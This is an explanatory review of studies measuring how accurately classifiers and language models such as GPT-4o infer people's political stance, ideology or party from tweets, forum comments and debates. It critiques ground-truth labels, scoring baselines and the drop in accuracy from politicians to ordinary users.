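# How reliably language models infer political stance from ordinary writing

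## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Political inference from text means judging from a person's writing which party, ideology or side of an issue they favour. Political scientists did this by hand with speeches and party programmes, and later with software that counts words or learns from labelled examples. A large language model, a program that learns to predict and produce text from a very large amount of writing, can attempt the same judgment from a one-sentence instruction. Social scientists use such judgments to measure opinion without running a survey. Campaigns can use them to tailor messages to individual voters, and governments and employers can use them to screen people. How far to rely on the answers depends on what the model is inferring and what the testers counted as correct.

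### Stance, ideology and party alignment

Stance is whether a writer is for, against or neutral towards one named target, such as a law or a candidate. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines it more simply as how a person would answer a proposition. Ideology is a person's general political position, which researchers usually place on a left-right scale. Party alignment is the party a person identifies with or leans towards.

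Suppose a woman writes on a neighbourhood forum, "Our property tax went up again and the road outside my house still has the same potholes." Her stance on the tax rise is fairly clear, but her party isn't. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Republicans, 58% of Democrats and 54% of independents said they paid too much tax. If the forum has as many Democrats as Republicans, and each group complains in proportion to those figures, about 52 of every 100 partisans who complain are Republicans. Guessing "Republican" from the post would be only slightly more accurate than guessing at random. Her ideology is just as unclear, since she might want a smaller council budget or the same budget with better roads.

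Knowing a person's party is not enough to determine their ideology. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative in 2025, while 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative. Labeling every Democrat liberal would therefore be wrong about four times in ten.

Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative emotion in a text. Burnham's example is the tweet "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but hostile to Donald Trump. A text can also express a stance toward a target it doesn't name. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, point out that someone who calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is probably against Trump.

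### What a text expresses and what its author believes

Burnham limits stance detection to the position that a text expresses, as a reader who knows the context would understand it. This excludes predicting a person's party from writing that does not discuss parties. Guessing how the woman with the potholes votes is a different task, because it relies on statistical links between politics and everything else people write about. A high score on stance detection is not evidence that a model can predict positions a text does not express. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this second task, using forum writing on subjects such as religion, cars and music.

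Expressed positions can also mislead. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) note in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* that many of the American parents who complained on Twitter in 2020 about schooling their children at home supported the lockdowns that had caused it. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this gap by distinguishing stance, a public statement, from attitude, a private evaluation. The two usually match, but they can differ when people joke, quote others or keep quiet.

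Text-level inference predicts a person's political stance from one text. User-level inference combines many of that person's texts, for instance by taking the most common prediction. Combining texts helps when the model's errors are scattered, because one misread joke matters little among fifty comments, but not when the same habit of speech misleads the model every time.

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on single messages mainly because facts about the people who write them are hard to get. Their position paper, which contains no new experiments, sets out a four-part agenda for user-level work. It calls for research on which beliefs and moral values go with which stances, and for datasets that record facts about writers, follow the same people over time and cover more languages than English. It also calls for methods that predict a person's stance on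 targets that were not in the model's training data, and for corrections to known biases, such as a model's tendency to judge a text's stance by its emotional tone. They also propose having a language model infer a writer's values from posts and then use those values to infer stance. As they acknowledge, this needs checking against the writers themselves, because values guessed from the posts add no new facts about the person, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong stance.

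The writing is mostly posts, comments, emails and essays by people who are not political professionals. Much of it is not about politics, and much of it is very short. In the Reddit data that Lee and colleagues collected, nearly nine in ten comments had five tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one). Stance is easier to infer from politicians' speeches, since politicians usually want their audience to know where they stand.

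Researchers do not always test a model on the kind of text they then apply it to. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to place political Facebook posts on a left-right scale. In validation, the model scored 98% and 84.5% on two collections of ready-made political statements. Neither collection consists of Facebook posts, so the model's error rate on those posts is unknown. Domain transfer is the problem of whether a method stays accurate on a new kind of writer or text.

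### Where the right answers come from

To score a model, testers need a ground truth, the answer against which they compare its judgment.

Survey answers come closest to asking the person directly. Joseph and colleagues compared the tweets of 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers on Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Timing complicated the comparison, because some people who said in the survey that they would refuse a vaccine later tweeted about getting one. The results also depended on which answers the researchers counted as neutral. The neutral group was 8% of respondents on Trump but 44% on vaccines, where it included everyone who was only "somewhat" likely or unlikely to get vaccinated. The sample was also self-selected, since only 14% of those surveyed supplied a Twitter name.

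Self-description, such as a party listed on a profile, is easier to collect but covers only people willing to give it. In the dataset that Lee and colleagues used from the debating site Debate.org, 3,511 of the 42,906 debaters had listed themselves as Republican or Democratic. People who declare a party may well write in a more partisan way than people who do not. Another method is to ask people to confirm a model's guess, but they may accept a description too vague to identify their stance. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated a model's description of their politics after a conversation with a chatbot. A sample description called the person pragmatic, evidence-minded and open to discussion, which many people would accept however they vote.

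A proxy label is one that researchers infer from behaviour and treat as the ground truth. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users Republican if they commented in the forum r/Conservative and their comments got more upvotes than downvotes, and did the same with r/democrats for Democrats. As a check, five of the researchers guessed the side of 50 commenters, and the majority guess matched the label 92% of the time. But the 50 comments came from the same two partisan forums, so the check shows that users with upvoted comments sound like partisans there, but not how they vote. Committed members are also probably easier to classify than lukewarm voters.

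Human annotators are the most common source of labels, and they often lack context. Burnham cites two tweets from a standard test set, both supporting the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision during its dispute with Trump. Annotators labeled one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the dispute. Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the author. Joseph and colleagues found that, excluding neutral survey answers, about a quarter of the people annotators judged to be against Trump had said in a survey that they supported him. Outside politics, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports a significant mismatch between the emotions readers assign to a text and those its author reports. A model that matches annotators perfectly may therefore have learned only how other people interpret a text.

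### Trained classifiers and zero-shot prompts

A supervised classifier learns from labelled texts, and researchers test it on labelled texts they held back. It needs new training for each task, and Burnham suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 examples per topic. Zero-shot prompting gives a language model only instructions, with no task-specific training. Lee and colleagues, for example, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether a writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

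Prompting makes a language model easier to use, but someone still has to collect labelled texts to find out how often the model is wrong. Because prompting is so simple, this step is easy to skip.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. It misleads when one group is much larger than the other, as in an invented sample of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans:

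| Method | Democrats right (of 80) | Republicans right (of 20) | Accuracy | F1, Democrats | F1, Republicans | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "Democrat" | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Toss a coin | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Use a model | 60 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The method that ignores the text altogether has the best accuracy. F1 corrects for this by combining two quantities for each class. Recall is the share of a class that the method finds: the model finds 14 of the 20 Republicans, or 0.70. (Researchers who compare groups of writers call a gap in recall between them the equal opportunity difference.) Precision is the share of the method's answers for a class that are right, which medical testers call positive predictive value. The model answers "Republican" 34 times, 14 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.41. F1 is the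 harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.41 × 0.70 / (0.41 + 0.70) ≈ 0.52

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so in a sample of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, the two groups count equally.

Guessing scores about 0.5 on both accuracy and macro F1 when there are two classes of equal size, and about 0.33 when there are three. A macro F1 of 0.65 on a balanced two-party test is only about 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Reports of a model's score should include this baseline, and preferably also the score of a simple classifier on the same texts.

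### How far human readers agree

If readers cannot agree on a label, a model's failure to match it means little. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of readers who choose the most popular label. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people read each tweet, and this percentage averaged 73.1%. The researchers then removed the tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed, more than a quarter of the total, which raised the average to about 82%. Removing unclear cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than classifying real posts.

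Percentages also include agreement by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a measure for three or more readers, removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The five readers in the Reddit check by Lee and colleagues reached 0.576. If they used both labels about equally often, chance agreement was 50%, so any two of them gave the same answer on roughly 79% of comments. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect, though these cut-offs are conventions.

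Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers and numerical scales. The usual advice is to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. A single average would have hidden how much agreement varied with confidence in the tweets that Joseph and colleagues studied. Annotators agreed almost completely when both felt very confident, but on the 61% of lockdown tweets where neither did, alpha was 0.40, meaning that they disagreed 60% as often as chance would predict.

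### What a choice between two parties leaves out

The prompts that Lee and colleagues wrote allowed only "Republican" or "Democratic" as an answer, and their data contained only people with one of those labels. This makes the test clean but unrepresentative of the American public. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans identified as Republicans in 2025, 27% as Democrats and 45% as independents. Most independents lean toward a party, but about one adult in ten neither identifies with a party nor leans toward one, and a model forced to choose will be wrong about all of these people.

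Whether leaners should be grouped with partisans is disputed. Clement (2026), in *Independents aren't just undercover partisans after all*, accepts that most of them think and vote much like partisans, but cites research on about 5,000 Americans in which dislike of their own party best predicted who would become independent. Shepard (2026), in *Why Americans Identify as Republicans and Democrats*, reports from a Pew Research Center survey that opposition to the other party's policies motivates leaners more than support for their own side's policies. So a post attacking Democrats may come from someone who doesn't much like Republicans.

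Other designs allow a wider range of answers. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) had 22 models score arguments from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or answer "NA" where an argument had no political content. The scale can represent moderates, who made up 33% of adults in Gallup's figures, and "NA" lets a model abstain when the text does not allow a judgment.

Abstaining is different from calling the writer neutral. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to choose "neutral" only if the tweet gave some sign of neutrality, and fewer than 1% of tweets qualified. Joseph and colleagues found that annotators almost never recognised the people whose survey answers were neutral, partly because people tended to tweet about a subject after they had made up their minds. A model that answers "neutral" whenever it finds no evidence therefore makes an unsupported claim about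 the person. However, a model that can abstain can raise its accuracy by declining the hard cases, so a fair test has to include how many people it declined to judge as well as its error rate on the others.

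## Twitter users in 2013: accurate on politicians, weak on ordinary people

Warnings that political classifiers fail on ordinary people predate large language models. In the early 2010s, computer scientists were reporting that software could tell Republican from Democratic Twitter users more than 90% of the time. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) noted that the users in those tests were mostly politicians and people who advertised their party, and measured accuracy on everyone else. Ruths had co-written one of the earlier papers. Their results come from programs that counted words and hashtags, so they don't estimate how well a current language model would do, but they show how much a reported accuracy can depend on whose writing the testers chose.

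### Three groups of users

In May 2012, Cohen and Ruths collected up to 1,000 of each person's latest tweets from three groups. One group was 397 governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. Another was 1,837 people whose profiles described them as Republican, Democratic, conservative or liberal. The researchers checked these profiles by hand because a search for party words also finds lines like "Can't stand liberals!"

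They intended the remaining group, the "politically modest" users, to represent typical people who sometimes mention politics. They started with 10,000 random English-speaking users in the United States whose profiles named no party. Nobody could read a thousand tweets from each user, so they needed a way to find political tweets without favouring strong partisans. They took the hashtags that politicians used most and removed any that one party had used at least 75 times more than the other. For each user, they then collected up to ten tweets containing one of the remaining neutral hashtags. Searching for partisan hashtags would have been easier, but it would have found people whose tweets made their party easy to identify.

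Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each of 1,500 users as Republican, Democratic or unknown. A user entered the modest group only if at least three workers named the same party. That left 327 people, about 3% of the original 10,000. (The paper's table of group sizes lists only 262, with no explanation of the difference.)

So the test does not measure accuracy on the other 97%, most of whom had probably written nothing that a stranger could use to infer their politics. Even among the 1,500 users whose political tweets the workers read, nearly four in five did not get a party label. The remaining labels are only readers' impressions of ten tweets per user. Workers earned ten cents for judging 25 users, which could mean reading 250 tweets, and some of their answers were probably careless. Careless labels would make a classifier look less accurate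 than it is, while keeping only the users on whom readers agreed makes it look more accurate.

### From 91% to 68%

The classifier was a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. It used the words, hashtags and mentions most typical of each party, along with facts such as how often a person tweeted. Cohen and Ruths measured its accuracy by cross-validation, which meant training it on nine tenths of a group, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had tested it on everyone in the group.

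| Group | Republicans | Democrats | Accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 203 | 194 | 91% | 51% |
| Self-declared partisans | 860 | 977 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest users | 105 | 157 | 68% | 60% |

The drop looks worse in the last column, which is calculated here from the group sizes. The classifier was 40 points better than a method that ignores the tweets on politicians, but only 8 points better on modest users. With 262 people, the 68% could be off by about six points in either direction by chance.

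Cohen and Ruths then trained the classifier on one group and tested it on another. In their table, the six results range from 54% to 72% accuracy. In the text, however, they write that a classifier trained on politicians was right about only 11% of modest users, and that the transferred classifiers did much worse than random guessing. Neither claim matches the table, which is more reliable. An accuracy of 11% would be very strange in a choice between two parties, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it 89% accurate.

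The table also does not label which side is the training group, so a classifier trained on politicians could have got either 66% or 54% of modest users right. Always answering "Democrat" would score 60%, so neither result is much use.

### Few partisan hashtags, many shared topics

Politicians are easy to classify partly because they repeat their party's phrases. Cohen and Ruths measured how often each group used the most partisan quarter of its hashtags, which would be about 25% of the time if people had no preference. The figure was 44% for politicians, 32% for self-declared partisans and 24% for modest users, who therefore showed no shared preference for partisan hashtags. The topics Republicans and Democrats discussed also overlapped more among modest users (61%) than among politicians (37%).

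The groups also differed in vocabulary. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians, 128th among self-declared partisans and 4,113th among modest users. Politicians and modest users shared only 9% of the features that best separated the parties in each group.

These findings suggest two reasons why a classifier trained on one group can fail on another. People in the new group may reveal less about their politics, in which case every method will struggle, including one trained on their own writing. Or they may reveal just as much in different words, in which case better training data would solve the problem. The 68% accuracy supports the first explanation, since the classifier had trained on modest users and still did badly.

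### Asking people directly

Politically modest users may have seemed hard to classify only because the crowd workers' labels were unreliable. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) addressed this by asking people about their own politics. They paid 3,938 Americans to take a survey, share their Twitter names and place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They dropped 399 people who chose "apathetic" or "other" and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each person. The sample was younger and more female than the country, but its members had not volunteered because they wanted to talk about politics.

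For comparison, the researchers built a dataset like those used in earlier studies, with 13,651 people who followed all four of the selected well-known politicians on one side and none of the four on the other. Political terms made up 2.6% to 3% of these people's words. Among the survey recruits, they made up 0.76% at both ends of the scale and 0.36% in the middle.

The researchers scored their classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table shows the results for a classifier that used only 234 political terms.

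| People tested | Trained on similar people | Trained on followers of politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of politicians | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Very conservative against very liberal | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| Conservative against liberal | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Moderately conservative against moderately liberal | 0.590 | 0.625 |

(The paper's caption and text disagree about which side of the original table is the training group. The figures here follow the text.)

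Training a classifier on one group of users and testing it on another lowered its scores very little. For moderates it raised them, perhaps because the followers of politicians supplied far more training data. A classifier trained on moderates scored 0.891 on followers of politicians but only 0.590 on other moderates. It had learned something useful about partisan language, but most moderates rarely used any, so scarcity of clues explains most of the drop in this study. Different vocabulary also played some part. When the classifier used 500 groups of related words in place of political terms, training on followers of politicians instead of the two extreme groups lowered its score on those groups from 0.785 to 0.708.

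Placing people on the full seven-point scale was harder still. The best method chose the right position 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the most common position. Most of its mistakes were one step off, which would matter little to a pollster but more to a self-described moderate who was labeled conservative. With moderates left out, predicted and self-reported positions had a correlation of 0.37, so the predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation between people.

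Some later results look much better. In *Party Prediction for Twitter*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) trained on American politicians and classified members of the public with more than 95% accuracy, but they used connections, such as whom a person followed or retweeted, rather than writing. Accuracy fell to 82% with hashtags and to 58% with mentions, the latter probably because partisans often mention opponents to attack them. These members of the public had also put words like "conservative" or "Biden" in their profiles, so they resemble the self-declared partisans of 2013 more than the modest users.

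The same paper illustrates how much this choice matters. The political scientist Pablo Barberá's method, which is based on the accounts people follow, correctly classified 78% of some 42,000 people whose party registration was on record. When Pelrine and colleagues ran it on their own users, it scored 96%.

### The same label can mean different things

Moving a classifier from one kind of text to another raises a further problem, because "liberal" and "conservative" may not describe the same difference in each. For *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das assembled three collections of American political writing: speeches from the Congressional Record, articles from the liberal website Salon and the conservative website Townhall, and entries from two online encyclopedias, the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia. All of this writing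 is openly political, so a lack of clues would not explain any difficulty in moving a classifier between the collections.

The classifiers did well when trained and tested on the same collection, with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.92 for the best method. When they were trained on one collection and tested on another, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and most were close to guessing. The highest scores came from training on Congress and testing on the two websites. Yan and colleagues think this is because journalists pick up politicians' phrases, and they found that new phrases typically reached the websites about two days after first appearing in Congress.

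The researchers also used each of their three classifiers to rank 500 active Wikipedia administrators by the political slant of their edits. The three rankings were almost uncorrelated. The administrator the congressional classifier ranked most liberal came 282nd and 487th in the other two. Anyone using only one classifier would have had a plausible-looking list and no sign of a problem.

A classifier might fail in this way because it has memorised quirks of its training texts. To check, the researchers added speeches from Congress to a training set of Salon and Townhall articles. If "liberal" meant the same thing in both sources, the speeches should have helped, or at least done no harm. But once the training set included a tenth or more of the website articles, adding the speeches made the classifier less accurate. It had evidently learned to tell Salon from Townhall, which is not quite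 the same as telling Democrats from Republicans. House style and favourite subjects could both be part of the difference.

Accuracy also falls over time. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on articles from 2006 and got an AUC of 0.87 on articles from 2007, but the score fell significantly on articles from later years. Political vocabulary changes quickly, so a classifier trained on one election's arguments may not recognise the next election's.

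Newer software has reduced this problem but not removed it. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, trained several small language models of the kind that preceded chatbots, using news articles, politicians' tweets, podcast descriptions and other texts. They trained each model on all but one of ten collections, then tested it on the one left out. The model that was most accurate on familiar text had an average F1 of 0.85 on that text and 0.64 on the left-out collection. A larger model did slightly better on the left-out collection (0.66) but worse on familiar text (0.75). Training on many kinds of text works better than training on one, but models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. None of the ten collections consists of writing by ordinary people. The tweets, for example, all come from members of the two parties' political class.

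### Have language models closed the gap?

A prompted language model needs no labelled tweets, so it avoids errors that come from training on the wrong labelled group. It was also trained on far more kinds of writing than any earlier classifier. Language models should do much better on ordinary people if the main obstacle is that ordinary people use different words from politicians, but should improve less if it is that most people give few clues to their politics.

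Language models do well at inferring politicians' party from their tweets. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), researchers ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier predicted the writer's party from a single tweet with an AUC of 0.935. The model's explicit answers were less accurate, partly because many of the tweets had no partisan content. Politicians are a special case, since a model may recognise a well-known speaker from its training data.

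Prompting also seems to help when methods developed on congressional speech are applied to the media. For *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), three research assistants rated the partisanship of television news segments. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs, compared with 0.82 for a standard model trained on congressional speeches. This is progress on a kind of transfer that earlier classifiers did poorly on, but the speakers are broadcasters, and the ratings measure how partisan they sound to other people.

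Evidence about ordinary people is much thinner. Lee and colleagues report that language models can infer party from forum posts about non-political subjects, but the writers had either declared a party or posted in partisan forums. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) devoted half of its search to tweets about the presidential candidates and half to trending topics, to find users who seldom discuss politics. GPT-4o then read each person's profile and tweets and estimated their vote in the 2024 American presidential election. With 1,054 users and a statistical adjustment for who is on the platform, the final poll predicted the correct winner in 50 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.).

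This does not show that the model was right about individuals. If 1,000 voters split evenly and a model misclassifies 200 on each side, its estimate will still be an even split. Nobody asked the 1,054 users how they voted, so the number of wrong guesses is unknown. The sample also averages about 21 people per state, far too few to forecast a state on their own, so much of the accuracy must have come from other information. The prompts included each state's 2020 result, and repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45 of the 51.

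Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the 2013 test with language models, in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the account names of 1,384 people who had described their own politics in a 2018 survey. The models could search the web for each account, then had to classify its owner as liberal, moderate or conservative and infer their age, gender and social class.

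The models got politics wrong more often than any other attribute. GPT-4o was right more than half the time, but o3 was not. Alizadeh and colleagues describe scores above 50% as well above chance. However, they had merged three of the survey's five answers, "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative", into one group, so the three resulting groups were probably far from equal in size. If most people were in the middle group, always answering "moderate" would also have scored above 50%. GPT-4o was also significantly less accurate on conservatives than on liberals or moderates.

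It is also unclear whether the models were judging people by their writing. In a separate experiment, the researchers created 48 fake accounts with invented politics, and Twitter (by then renamed X) suspended 21 of them. The models could see only a name and a picture for the suspended accounts, but none abstained for lack of posts, and they were about as accurate as on the other accounts. The sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that a model may answer confidently from a name and a face when it has no posts to read.

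Several features of the survey test could have lowered the scores. Only 18% of the original survey sample lived in the United States, and "liberal" means different things in different countries. Seven years had also passed between the survey and the paper, long enough for some people to change their minds. GPT-4o and o3 are now old models, and newer ones may detect clues that they missed.

The results therefore don't show how much of the 2013 gap remains. Pelrine and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT's success with politicians' tweets might not carry over to the public, and suggested testing it on general users. Three years later, no published study appears to have tested the same language model on both politicians and ordinary people who reported their own politics in a survey.

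## Debate.org and Reddit: party alignment from posts that are not about politics

The Twitter studies left open whether people who seldom mention politics reveal their party in other ways. They might, because party in the United States correlates with many tastes and habits, such as the cars people drive and the music they like. Lee and colleagues tested this by finding people whose party they could establish, excluding what those people wrote about politics, and having two language models guess their party from the rest.

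### The writers and their labels

Debate.org was a website where two people argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. The archive covers October 2007 to September 2018 and includes 3,511 debaters with a listed party, of whom 1,776 were Republicans and 1,735 were Democrats. Lee and colleagues combined everything a person wrote in one debate into a single text, which gave 22,265 texts. The person who opened each debate chose one of 23 categories for it, such as Religion, Cars or Politics. The researchers counted debates in the Politics category as political and all others as general.

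On Reddit, the researchers used a favourable reception in r/Conservative or r/democrats as a proxy for party alignment. In September 2024 they collected the comments on 1,000 popular posts in each forum, dropped people whose comments had more downvotes than upvotes on average, and drew 1,000 people at random from each group. They then collected up to 100 of each person's latest comments anywhere on Reddit, and removed those from the two source forums because the labels were based on comments there. They combined each person's comments in a given forum into one text, and GPT-4o sorted the forums into the Debate.org categories by their descriptions. The final dataset had 45,960 texts by 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats.

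Some details of this procedure are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that nearly nine in ten of the roughly 194,000 Reddit comments they collected had five tokens or fewer, and that they discarded comments of under ten tokens. That would leave at most about 22,000 comments, too few to make 45,960 texts. They may have applied the limit after joining the comments, or the comments may have been longer than they report, so it is unclear how much writing the models had for each judgment. Their list of the most common political forums in the data also starts with r/Conservative, which they say they excluded. If some of its comments stayed in, the Reddit scores for political texts may be too high, though the scores for general texts would not change.

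### Judging a single text

Each prompt contained one text and asked the model to choose between the two parties and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o returned a usable answer for 96% of the Debate.org texts and 97% of the Reddit texts. Llama 3.1 8B often broke the required format, so the researchers added two sample answers to its prompt. These labelled support for universal healthcare as Democratic and support for lower business taxes as Republican.

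For comparison, the researchers trained conventional classifiers on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had used every text for testing. The table gives the macro F1 for single texts, where guessing scores 0.5, and each row includes the score of the best trained classifier.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
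| Debate.org, all | 0.647 | 0.619 | 0.615 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.681 | 0.623 |
| Debate.org, general | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.612 |
| Reddit, all | 0.624 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.670 | 0.659 |
| Reddit, general | 0.606 | 0.520 | 0.579 |

In their main text, Lee and colleagues compare GPT-4o's scores on all texts (0.647 and 0.624) with the trained classifiers' scores on general texts (0.612 and 0.579), which makes GPT-4o's lead look larger than it is. On general texts alone, GPT-4o leads by 0.007 on Debate.org, which the researchers call insignificant, and by 0.027 on Reddit. Llama did worse than the best trained classifier on general texts from both sites, and on Reddit it was barely better than guessing. GPT-4o had a clear advantage only on political texts, though it needed no labelled examples.

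### Combining a person's texts

The scores rise when the researchers combine the answers for all of a person's texts. They compared three methods, which can disagree. Suppose a model has judged one person's comments in five forums (the person and the answers are invented):

| Forum | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Democratic | 1 |
| Baseball | Democratic | 2 |
| Films | Democratic | 2 |
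| Cars | Republican | 2 |
| Personal finance | Republican | 5 |

Majority vote ignores confidence and takes the most common answer, which here is Democratic by three to two.

The confidence-weighted average counts each Democratic answer as 0 and each Republican answer as 1, and gives confident answers more weight:

score = sum of (confidence × answer) / sum of confidence = (2 + 5) / (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 5) = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

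The score is above 0.5, so the person counts as a Republican.

The maximum-confidence method keeps only the texts with the highest confidence and takes a majority vote among them. Here only the personal finance comment is left, so the answer is again Republican. If that comment was sarcastic, both methods that use confidence are wrong and the simple vote is right.

The confidence scores helped a good deal. From general texts alone, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org with the maximum-confidence method and 0.682 with the weighted average. On Reddit it scored 0.799 and 0.772, respectively. With two groups of equal size, a score near 0.8 means that about one person in five is assigned to the wrong party. The maximum-confidence method also used very little writing, keeping an average of 2.4 of about 21 general texts per person on Reddit and 1.6 of 5.4 on Debate.org.

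The trained classifiers did not get the same help. Lee and colleagues combined their answers by majority vote only, on the grounds that such classifiers produce no confidence scores. But two of the types they used, logistic regression and naive Bayes, calculate a probability for every answer, which could have served the same purpose. In the cross-validated comparison on Reddit's general texts, the best trained classifier scored 0.619 per person, GPT-4o with majority vote 0.642, and GPT-4o with weighting 0.693. More than two thirds of GPT-4o's lead therefore came from a step that the trained classifiers never got to use. (GPT-4o's scores are lower here than the 0.799 above, probably because the cross-validation split each person's texts into five parts.)

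### What the confidence score measures

The model writes the confidence score as part of its answer. The score is not a calculated probability, so a higher score does not guarantee greater accuracy, but in this test higher scores did go with more accurate answers. GPT-4o's macro F1 was around 0.5, roughly chance, on texts where it reported a confidence of 1, the lowest score, and above 0.8 where it reported the highest. Low scores were more common on Reddit than on Debate.org.

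High confidence seems to occur mostly with political content. To check their results, Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find and remove political texts from the general ones, and most of the texts it removed had a confidence of 4 or 5. So when the maximum-confidence method picks two or three texts out of 21, they are probably the ones closest to politics.

### Topics and words

Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.750 per person on political debates and 0.742 on religious ones. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) came next among the examples the researchers give, while sports, music, fashion and films were much less informative. The ranking of subjects was fairly stable across models and sites. GPT-4o's and Llama's scores by category correlated at 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit, and GPT-4o's scores on the two sites correlated at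 0.67. This suggests that the writing itself is the main limit on accuracy for subjects like sports and fashion, so a better model might not do much better on them.

Party alignment was easier to infer in categories whose texts resembled political texts (a correlation of 0.57 on Debate.org) and in categories that shared users with Politics (0.63). Lee and colleagues point out that the two are hard to separate, because people who argue about politics may bring its vocabulary into other discussions.

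To find which words signaled party alignment, the researchers took each word in a category and averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained it. "Penny", "foods", "space" and "car" had low averages. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high ones, as did "Tesla" in the car forums, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o also classified texts with high-confidence words most accurately.

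Democrats used some of these words, such as "EV", "Rivian" and "Taylor Swift", far more than Republicans did. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so on those subjects the model must have relied on how people wrote about them. However, a text that mentions abortion usually contains other political words, and an average cannot show which of them mattered. Deleting a word and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

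### How much politics remained

In this study, "general" means filed under a heading other than Politics, so the general categories can include political topics. On Debate.org, an argument about abortion could count as Health and one about the minimum wage as Economics. On Reddit, the general categories included r/MarchAgainstNazis (Society), r/FOXNEWS (News), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (Philosophy), r/climateskeptics (Science) and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes (Funny), so it is not very surprising that a model could infer a party from comments there.

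To deal with this, the researchers trained the separate classifier on half of the users and used it to remove political-looking texts by the other half. The table shows the macro F1 on the remaining texts.

| Method | Debate.org, GPT-4o | Debate.org, Llama | Reddit, GPT-4o | Reddit, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single text | 0.608 | 0.615 | 0.578 | 0.528 |
| Majority vote | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.613 | 0.502 |
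| Confidence-weighted | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.709 | 0.646 |
| Maximum confidence | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.722 | 0.745 |

GPT-4o's best score on Debate.org hardly changed, but on Reddit it fell from 0.799 to 0.722, losing about a quarter of its margin over guessing. Even 0.722 may be too high, because the filter probably left many political texts in the Reddit data. Its macro F1 for telling political from general texts there was only 0.673, partly because it was trained on the same loose categories.

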